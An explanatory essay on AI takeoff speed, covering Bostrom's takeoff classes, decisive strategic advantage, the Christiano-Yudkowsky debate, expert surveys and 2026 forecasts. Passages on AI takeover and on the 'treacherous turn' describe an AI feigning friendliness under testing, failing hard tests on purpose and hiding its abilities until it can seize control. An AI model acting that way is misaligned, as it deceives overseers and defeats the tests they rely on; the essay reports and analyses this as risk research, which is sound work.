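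Speed also affects who could respond. Bostrom expected news of a slow takeoff to get out. Only a small group of insiders might know about a moderate one, although a government that was already watching the project could nationalise it or shut it down. A fast takeoff would be over before anyone could do either, so an outsider who wanted to stop it would have to act beforehand, on the suspicion that the project was close to one. Once it began, people could at most carry out a simple plan drawn up in advance, which Bostrom compared to opening the "nuclear suitcase".

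Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could be especially turbulent. If cheap digital workers flooded the labour market over a few years, mass protests might push governments to guarantee everyone an income, and small groups might gain unusual influence. He didn't know whether the upheaval would hinder a sensible response or make bolder solutions possible.

### One winner or several

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* is about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A project with this advantage might form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democracy.

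If one AI is going to dominate, its goals matter more than anything else, since no court, market or rival could restrain it afterwards. If dozens of comparable AIs emerge together, laws and treaties still matter, and one badly designed AI is less likely to be fatal.

To see how large a lead might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The follower was 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. He concluded that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several would very probably go through a slow one together, and that a moderate takeoff "could easily go either way".

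His figures support this. Suppose the gap between the two best AI projects resembles one of these six. A leader whose takeoff lasts a week would finish before its follower starts in all six cases. A leader whose takeoff lasts anywhere between five months and just under three years would do so in three, and one whose takeoff lasts ten years would do so in none.

Six races are a small sample, though, and the gaps depend on what counts as catching up. Bostrom's table dates the first Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, the year after the American one, so his 36-month gap must end with a later Soviet design.

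A lead in time also doesn't guarantee domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. In the comments on Katja Grace's reading group post about the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers argued about whether it could have. One thought that bombing Soviet cities would have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany, and would have survived losing a few cities.

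In a guest reply for the same post, Paul Christiano doubted that a small project could get a decisive lead at all. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

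That is a very large jump, but the figure depends on the team being small. A project already spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold rise to reach the same level. A commenter added that a project needn't outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to take theirs.

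### Why the last stage matters more than the whole

Bostrom then shows that two projects' takeoffs can overlap and still produce one winner. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The first nine months take an AI from human level to the crossover, and the last three take it from there to strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover, and the leader can then disable it.

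The result depends on the last stage being shorter than the lead, and the length of the first stage makes no difference. If the climb to the crossover took twenty years instead of nine months, the leader would still finish three months before the follower reached the crossover. Bostrom would class that takeoff as slow, and in his first analysis slow takeoffs let several projects go through the takeoff at the same time.

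Box 4's equation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that two projects follow the same curve six months apart and learn nothing from each other. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to ability, then when the leader's AI reaches a thousand times its ability at the crossover, the follower's has reached less than four times that baseline, so the leader's AI is about 260 times as able. If recalcitrance is constant, the leader takes 13 years to reach the same level, and its AI is then only 1.26 times as able as the follower's.

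Bostrom's admission that a takeoff might be slow softens his strategic conclusions less than one might expect. For a single project to win, progress must accelerate late in the takeoff, which can happen however long the takeoff lasts. A long, gentle approach to human level is therefore only weak evidence that power will end up spread among many projects.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a similar argument about the United States and China. A small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research. IAPS does not think that automating it a week early would bring supremacy by itself. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably keep its power.

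The leader also has to stop its rival from copying it. Bostrom thought this might be easier for an AI than for a company or a state, because an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. He also thought that even a rival that watched the leader closely might need many months to switch to the better approach. One of Grace's readers asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another suggested that the government might have the wrong computers, or might take too long to realise that its own approach was going to lose. Neither delay looks certain, and in Bostrom's example a theft just before the crossover would erase the lead.

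### What the later chapters assume

Bostrom argues in chapter 8 that the default outcome of an intelligence explosion could well be catastrophe. Tom Adamczewski, who worked at Bostrom's institute, examined what this argument needs. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that it relies on a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in the ability of one AI, in three places:

- **A single winner.** To get a decisive strategic advantage, an AI has to be far more able than every other AI in the world. If progress is gradual, the others are only slightly behind.
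- **No trial and error.** Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. If AIs stay at each level of ability for a while, people can watch small accidents happen and correct the faults that cause them.
- **The treacherous turn.** This is Bostrom's name for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong.

In a treacherous turn, an AI with bad goals is tested in a closed environment and works out that its makers will release it if it seems friendly and shut it down if it doesn't. It therefore acts friendly, and may also fail some of the harder tests on purpose. Its makers see only good results and release it. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues the goals it had all along. Bostrom sums this up as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

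If ability rises gradually, there should first be AIs clever enough to try this but not clever enough to get away with it. People would catch some of them and learn what to look for.

Adamczewski's criticism is strongest on trial and error. Bostrom writes that a catastrophic failure "eliminates the opportunity to try again", which is true of the last failure but not of smaller ones that might come before it. The number of smaller failures people would see depends on the speed of takeoff, which chapter 4 left uncertain, and Bostrom's later argument doesn't account for that uncertainty. He opens chapter 8 by recalling that the first superintelligence "might well" get a decisive strategic advantage, then works out what its goals would lead it to do. A later chapter covers worlds with many competing AIs, but his case for expecting catastrophe depends on one AI gaining that advantage.

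The criticism is weaker against the single winner, because Bostrom's year-long race produces one without a jump. It applies only partly to the treacherous turn. In one version Bostrom gives, the AI has nothing to hide until late. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, which it does by being helpful and earning money until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Checking earlier AIs for lies would not reveal this problem, because they wouldn't be lying. Bostrom also describes a world in which driverless cars and military robots become safer as they improve over decades. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, so the slow progress makes them less careful.

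Even when people see the faults, they may not be able to fix them. A commenter on Adamczewski's document imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement about what to do, bans in some countries and faster work in others. The commenter was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less confident the faster the takeoff.

### A decisive lead without a jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could win even if progress stayed gradual and many projects took part. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and still put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

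He started from the claim that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be worth as much as those thirty years.

Kokotajlo described a simple model to explain how a project could get so far ahead without outpacing the rest of the world. In it, each project can use all public innovations plus the ones it keeps to itself. As an invented example, suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leading project makes and keeps 10 more, and its nearest rival makes and keeps 8. After three years, the leader can use 330 innovations, the rival 324 and everyone else 300. The leader made fewer than a tenth of the innovations it can use, but its lead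 grows every year.

That margin is still small, because the rival gains 108 innovations a year and will have 330 of its own about three weeks later. In the model, hoarding can widen a lead, but turning a three-week lead into one of years takes a much larger difference between the projects, or innovations that strongly speed up further innovation.

Kokotajlo thought a lead of six months was plausible. He wrote that it would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own assumption of a 10- to 100-fold speed-up gives 5 to 50 years. The speed-up would have to be at least 60-fold for six months to equal the 30 years he thought decisive.

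Kokotajlo expected spies and leaks to become only slightly more common, because people and institutions would be much the same as now. He also thought a project could keep its inventions secret and live on investors' money for years, as Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had been doing at a loss of around a billion dollars a year. Christiano objected in the comments on the post that a project that refused to sell its technology would fall behind those that sold theirs and spent the income on more research. In an economy growing as fast as they were both assuming, he argued, the secretive project's backers would soon be poor compared with the backers of other projects. Kokotajlo partly accepted this and suggested that a government could fund such a project out of taxes, which would grow with the economy.

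Another commenter pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from great powers, which already made up a large part of the world. A project that spent a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double roughly seventeen times to equal it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's people and wealth, and ruled it three years later. Grace's readers had discussed the same case in 2014 and noted that European diseases and many local allies had helped Cortés. Kokotajlo thought an AI could have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the end.

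Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", and he never published the improved version he had promised. His 30 per cent figure is therefore unreliable. But Bostrom's race between two projects doesn't depend on military history, and it supports the more modest conclusion that gradual progress makes a single winner less likely without ruling one out.

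### Gradual and still dangerous

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that a less powerful version of any technology usually comes first. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a survey of the dispute, quotes him as expecting "AI which is merely very powerful" some years before "incredibly powerful AI". The earlier AI might already make the world economy grow by 50 per cent a year.

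Christiano defines "slow" takeoff in terms of economic growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be by far the fastest economic change in history.

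A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could also be a fast takeoff in Bostrom's. Suppose that AIs below human level double world output between 2040 and 2044, and that in 2045 an AI goes from human level to far beyond all humanity in a week. Both Christiano's prediction and Yudkowsky's would then come true. The disagreement is partly about different periods, since Bostrom measures takeoff from human level and Christiano is mainly concerned with what happens before it. Christiano said in an interview that people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress would be very quick by the time AI reached human level. In his view, the world would already have changed a great deal by then.

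In Christiano's account of how gradual change could be dangerous, as the philosopher Will MacAskill described it, AIs slowly gain more and more power while being "somewhat misaligned with human interests". People train them on what they can measure, such as profits or reported accidents, and get more of that instead of what they want. Even if no single AI defeats all the others, people lose control of the future if AIs as a group come to make most of the decisions.

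This account of the danger doesn't need a fast takeoff, but Christiano still has to explain why people wouldn't correct the faults while the AIs were weak. One possible reason is that a slightly misaligned AI can be very profitable, so its owners have little reason to switch it off. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's versions of the older ones. The arguments about the other risks Adamczewski listed, including misuse of AI and war between great powers, are also less detailed. Those risks don't depend on a jump either, but he thought they would rarely threaten humanity's whole future.

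MacAskill took this as a sign that the basic assumptions had changed since Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people had only become less confident in a sudden jump, because Christiano and Yudkowsky still agree on how a generally superhuman AI would affect the rate of progress. That is right about the mechanics of growth but less reassuring about strategy, because someone who fears one runaway AI will want to prepare for different things than someone who fears a million slightly greedy ones.

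### Whether to plan for the fast case

A common response to uncertainty about takeoff speed is to plan for a fast takeoff even if it seems unlikely, because early work matters most in that case. Bostrom makes a similar argument about governments in chapter 5. He says private individuals can do the most good in scenarios where the big players haven't noticed what is happening, so activists may want to focus on those scenarios even if they expect governments to end up in charge. Grace replied that activists can also try to change whether the big players notice.

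An invented example can test the reply. Erin gives a fast takeoff a 10 per cent chance, a moderate one 50 per cent and a slow one 40 per cent. Felix, who believes in hard takeoff, puts the chances at 90, 10 and 0 per cent. Both are considering an early safety research programme that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in a fast takeoff, 4 in a moderate one and 1 in a slow one.

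| | Fast | Moderate | Slow | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 10% × 10 = 1.0 | 50% × 4 = 2.0 | 40% × 1 = 0.4 | 3.4 points |
| Felix | 90% × 10 = 9.0 | 10% × 4 = 0.4 | 0% × 1 = 0 | 9.4 points |

Erin's doubts cut the programme's value by nearly two-thirds, but lowering the risk of catastrophe by 3.4 percentage points is still worth a great deal. If the programme is cheap, she and Felix should both pay for it. Yudkowsky had this situation in mind in 2001 when he recommended overdesign that costs very little.

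But only 1.0 of Erin's 3.4 points comes from the fast case. The research does two and a half times as much good in a fast takeoff as in a moderate one, but she thinks a moderate takeoff is five times as likely, so the moderate case contributes twice as many points. She has good reason to fund early work, but not to design it around a takeoff that lasts a weekend.

The answer changes again if the money could instead strengthen governments' ability to respond. Suppose this would cut the risk by 1 point in a fast takeoff, 6 in a moderate one and 5 in a slow one. The expected cut is then 5.1 points on Erin's probabilities and 1.5 on Felix's, so she should now fund governments and he should still fund the research. If Erin raised her probability of a fast takeoff and kept the other two in the same proportion, she would switch to the research at about 24 per cent. Her doubts about speed affect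 her choice here because the money can fund only one of the two precautions.

Some plans do harm if takeoff happens at a different speed than they assume, as the commenter Phil argued against Yudkowsky in 2008. A hypothetical secret crash project to build a safe AI before anyone else would cut the risk by 10 points if takeoff is fast, but raise it by 2 points if takeoff is moderate or slow, because it would start a race and wreck the trust that a treaty would need. Felix expects the project to cut the risk by 8.8 points. Erin expects it to add 0.8 points, even though its benefit in a fast takeoff is five times its harm in a slower one.

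None of these numbers is an estimate. Nobody has measured how much a given programme would reduce the risk at each speed, and the claim that early work matters most in a fast takeoff is open to doubt. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in an hour, by a route nobody had foreseen, early research might turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI and do no good.

### How the two views divide on policy

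After Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff at length in late 2021, Astral Codex Ten spelled out what each view implies for policy. If takeoff is gradual, as Christiano expects, people will see the change coming. They can test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments, but no single actor will be in control, and the outcome will depend on the usual messy politics and competition. If takeoff is fast, as Yudkowsky expects, there will be little warning, so alignment theory has to be finished beforehand, without experiments. Whoever builds the first AI that takes off then controls the whole process and, if they are wise, can get it right without lobbying anyone. People who expect a slower takeoff should therefore work more on steering governments and companies and less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

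Yudkowsky did not think that smooth progress would necessarily give people a warning. Regulators can delay a useful product for years, so AI might transform laboratories long before it affects economic growth. He said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide its abilities. In the post's illustration, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year, so people see no sign of danger until the end, even though its ability rises smoothly.

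If he is right, waiting for warning signs is unsafe even in a gradual takeoff. Christiano answered that people can choose other measures, such as AI revenue or test scores, and that he was willing to predict gradual progress on any of them. This answers the point about regulation better than the one about concealment, because an AI that hides its abilities can also deliberately do badly on tests.

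They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at it will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. The reply is fair. Planners learn little from the order of events without knowing the time between them, since a government that needs two years to pass a law can't pass one in response to a five-day warning.

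An Astral Codex Ten post put Christiano's own chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, using his economic definition rather than Bostrom's. That is high enough to give even Christiano, the best-known gradualist, a reason to support some work that would help only in a fast takeoff. The post concluded that people should prepare for both fast and slow takeoffs and worry about the odds only where there are real trade-offs.

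A smooth takeoff may not be safer than a fast one. Raemon, a commenter quoted in the post, found Christiano's world potentially more frightening. Some people who expect a fast takeoff plan around a "pivotal act", a single decisive step by which the first safe AI would stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Such a plan assumes that the world will change little before the act. In a gradual takeoff, other AIs will have changed the world several times by then, and some quite stupid ones might have done fatal damage before any AI learned to improve itself.

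Yudkowsky's more recent advice is that everyone should stop trying to build superintelligence. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the companion website to his book with Nate Soares, argues that it makes no difference who builds it, because nobody knows how to give it the preferences they want. This advice depends much more on whether people can control an AI than on how fast it improves. Someone who thinks nobody could control the result has the same reason to stop whether they expect takeoff to last ten years or a day. Someone who expects a one-day takeoff but completely trusts the leading laboratory's methods has a reason to race.

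## Surveys and forecasts of when takeoff begins and how long it lasts

A government that needs two years to pass a law has to know both when a takeoff will begin and how long it will last. In 1996 Yudkowsky derived both from the same number. Bostrom treated them separately in 2014 and hedged the start date much more heavily than the duration.

### How the date came apart from the speed

Yudkowsky used the two-year doubling time of computing speed to calculate both the date when computers would catch up with the brain and the four-year length of the takeoff. In the passage that Goertzel quotes from the essay, the numbers "match" in 2021. If that is the year when computers catch up with the brain, the takeoff would end in 2025. A shorter doubling time would have made the takeoff start earlier and take less time.

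Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI was near, or that anyone could predict its date with any precision. He called it only "somewhat likely" this century. The book's first chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, described history as a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the one before, but Bostrom put little weight on the pattern and denied that his book was about "exponential growth".

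Leaving out a date made the argument much harder to refute. Yudkowsky's date of 2021 has passed, but even a century without superintelligence would be only mild evidence against Bostrom's "somewhat likely". This partly supports Goertzel's charge that Bostrom avoided claims that events could definitely prove wrong. Still, someone who doesn't know the date should give a wide range, and Bostrom's advice hardly needed a narrow one. Goertzel read him as holding that even a 1 per cent chance of human-level AI arriving soon would be a major risk.

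Yudkowsky had also become much less definite about dates by then. In a draft of his 2013 report, he put his median date for an intelligence explosion at about 2035 and the researcher Carl Shulman's at about 2080. Both men had very broad ranges, but Yudkowsky thought the 45-year gap was too large to ignore.

### The survey Bostrom used

Bostrom drew on a questionnaire for expert opinion on dates in his first chapter. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent it out in 2012 and 2013, and they published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point. The table gives the median answers.

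| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
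| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Over all groups, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

The bottom row depends heavily on who replied. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The artificial general intelligence group, whose members were committed to building human-level AI, supplied 42 per cent of all replies. They thought superintelligence within thirty years was 90 per cent likely, compared with 50 per cent among the most cited researchers. Other audiences had been far more sceptical. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 50 of 123 people said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years.

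Bostrom disagreed with the respondents about both onset and speed. On onset, he thought a 10 per cent chance of having no human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. The figure was low partly because 28 people answered "never" when asked for the year by which they would be 90 per cent confident of human-level AI, and Müller and Bostrom left them out when they calculated the median of 2075.

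Goertzel noted that many of the experts expected a significant gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI, and that Bostrom thought the gap would more likely be years than decades. So Bostrom was more cautious than the experts about when a takeoff would start, but he expected it to be faster once it did.

Bostrom's disagreement with the experts about speed is harder to measure than his disagreement about dates. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the experts gave a low probability to "a fast takeoff", meaning one of under two years, but most takeoffs of that length would be moderate by the definitions in *Superintelligence*. The book's line between moderate and slow takeoffs falls at around ten years, which the survey did not ask about. Someone who expected the transition to take five years could therefore have given the same answers as someone who expected twenty-five, although Bostrom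 would have agreed only with the first. The survey's endpoint was also easier to reach, because it required machines to surpass every individual human, whereas Bostrom's takeoff ends when they surpass all of humanity combined.

### What later surveys found

Katja Grace, who had run the reading group on Bostrom's book, later conducted a much larger survey with Sandkühler and other colleagues. They questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and published the results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They defined human-level AI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

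In 2023, the researchers as a group gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2047. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, which had a smaller sample, so it moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. Opinion about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level hardly changed. In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching that level. The chance of this happening within thirty years rose from 50 to 60 per cent.

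Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about the argument that, if AIs do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was that the argument had an "even chance" of being broadly correct. When asked about a dramatic increase in the pace of technology within two years of human-level AI, respondents gave a median probability of 20 per cent. Grace and colleagues concluded that the typical respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. Bostrom's view looks close to the mainstream when compared with the first answer, but rather bold given the second.

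The dates depend on wording even more. Some respondents had to name the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, and others had to give its probability by a given year. The first group's even-chance date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that does every task better could presumably do every job. Because a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years, surveys can't settle whether Bostrom was right to expect later dates than the experts did. They do show that opinions vary widely and that few researchers were confident either way about an explosion. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Nobody has a record of predicting takeoffs, since no one has seen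 one.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AIs would become better at coding and then gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

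This divide has at least two possible explanations. People inside the companies may have seen evidence that academics hadn't, or people who believe in explosive growth may be more likely to join a company that is trying to bring it about. The interviews aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The sample is also small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

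The idea has become more respectable since Rees placed Vinge at the visionary fringe. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the co-authors. Co-authoring a paper on this possibility does not necessarily mean they expect it to happen, though.

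Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments guests had made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the current state of the technology but not on how fast capability would arrive or whether people could recover from a failure. Two people who disagree on both of those questions might still give a survey the same date.

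### Why a gradual takeoff can bring trouble sooner

Whether a slow takeoff gives people more time depends on which date is held fixed. Suppose one forecaster, Gita, expects the rise to superintelligence to take ten years, and another, Hugo, expects it to take a week. If both think it will start in 2040, Gita has until 2050 and Hugo has until the following week. If both think it will *finish* in 2040, Gita should expect upheaval from 2030, including new weapons, frightened governments and AIs taking over office work, while Hugo should expect the 2030s to be fairly normal. In that case Gita gets more warning than Hugo, but superintelligence arrives no later and the upheaval starts ten years earlier.

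The second case is closer to Christiano's view, in which AI transforms the economy before it reaches the point from which Bostrom measures takeoff. It also means that people who expect gradual progress should revise their forecasts more in response to what they see. If AI has had little effect on the world so far, Gita can conclude that superintelligence is probably still some years off, but Hugo can't, because he didn't expect to see any effect beforehand. Once the effects become large, Gita has much more reason than Hugo to move her forecast earlier.

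People counting on an economic boom as a warning may not get one. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and AIs might take over without first making everyone richer.

Outsiders may miss other signs of takeoff if AI companies keep their best systems to themselves. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 researchers in their study expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models able to do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them in-house, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

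The reasons participants usually gave for secrecy were competition and a shortage of computing power. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting the machines to customers. A startup founder answered that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing revenue. That gives them a good reason to sell a model, but not necessarily their best one. Another participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. In that case, a takeoff could look sudden to people outside the company even if its staff had watched it happen gradually.

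### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has published unusually detailed forecasts and revised them often. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AIs go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Eight months later, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed.

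Three months later, the forecasts had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

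Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues then extended recent trends in several ways:

- If AIs' judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving along a straight line, the superhuman researcher arrives between July and September 2027.
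- If the speed-up that staff say they get from AI keeps growing exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.
- If they keep only those runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median date is February 2027.

These results agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on the same recent evidence about one company, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an AI speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November. They accepted that the model was wrong but had not worked out why.

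In these forecasts the date of takeoff again depends on the feedback loop, as it did for Yudkowsky in 1996. In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less in the years before coding was fully automated. In November 2026 it moved them earlier because AI seemed to be speeding up research more. The start and speed of takeoff are independent only while people do nearly all the research. If AIs already do much of it before they reach human level, a stronger loop makes takeoff start sooner and take less time.

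An assessment of *AI 2027* also links a later takeoff to a longer one. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff they had placed within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, beginning almost a year later and lasting about eighteen months instead of twelve. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which would shorten both the delay and the takeoff.

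Even these alarming forecasts describe a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. A simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, one of those Lifland and colleagues consulted, gives about a year to superintelligence if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. People could respond within a year, but not if they needed most of that time to agree on what was happening.

The effects on most workplaces could take much longer, because people and organisations have to change before they can make full use of a new technology. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its doctors, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy its regulator. Bostrom's classes measure only how fast the AI improves, so a takeoff could be over within a year while hospitals were still adapting to earlier AI. Such delays matter much less when an AI company automates its own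 research, because it is both developer and user, or when an AI acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

### Bostrom on the best time to build superintelligence

Bostrom has returned to timing, this time to ask which date people should *choose*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it at once raises life expectancy when

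(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If safety research reduces the risk over time, it may be better to wait, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the simplest version of his model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the present death rate of 1 in 40 a year, and m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a best delay of a little over seven years, by which time the risk is just under 10 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best delay is zero.

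Bostrom then assumes that safety research goes much faster once developers have a human-level system to study, and slows again after the first year or so. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

Bostrom doesn't discuss at length how his "slow to berth" plan depends on takeoff speed. He treats deployment as a single event that people can postpone, though he allows that it may be a continuous process. In a moderate takeoff, a company might be able to pause for six months when its AI is near human level. In a takeoff lasting hours, it would have to arrange the pause beforehand, and the AI would have to stay paused. The plan works only if someone has time to react, but *Superintelligence* advised preparing for the possibility that nobody would.

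He also thinks that a badly designed pause could make the takeoff faster. If hardware and algorithms kept improving while people held back the AIs themselves, a large overhang would build up, and progress after the pause might be "explosive" and riskier than steady progress. In 2014 he considered an algorithm overhang less likely than a hardware overhang, but he now warns of both. A long pause has another drawback in his model, because AIs just short of human level might already help people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or destabilise politics. These early dangers of a gradual takeoff are a reason to keep the pause short.

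*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives only part of Bostrom's view of when to build superintelligence. In a note at the top of the forum version, he explained that he had also meant to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but had left that for work that "might never get done". His calculations leave out people who don't yet exist. If they were included, a 10 per cent risk of extinction could justify a much longer wait.

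Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's "swift to harbor", but much of the disagreement is about timing. Bostrom worries that a pause might come too early, achieve nothing, and leave people less willing to pause again when it would help. If a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, a pause that begins now would be much closer to the late stage at which he thinks a pause does the most good.

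## Measurements of how hard AI is to improve

How long a takeoff lasts depends largely on how much harder AI becomes to improve as it gets better. Bostrom had almost no measurements of this difficulty, which he called recalcitrance, in 2014, so he argued mainly from ways in which it *could* be low. Since then, AI has gone from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing most of its makers' code. His suggestions can now be compared with what happened, and economists have begun to estimate how much harder AI becomes to improve.

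### What happened to the overhangs

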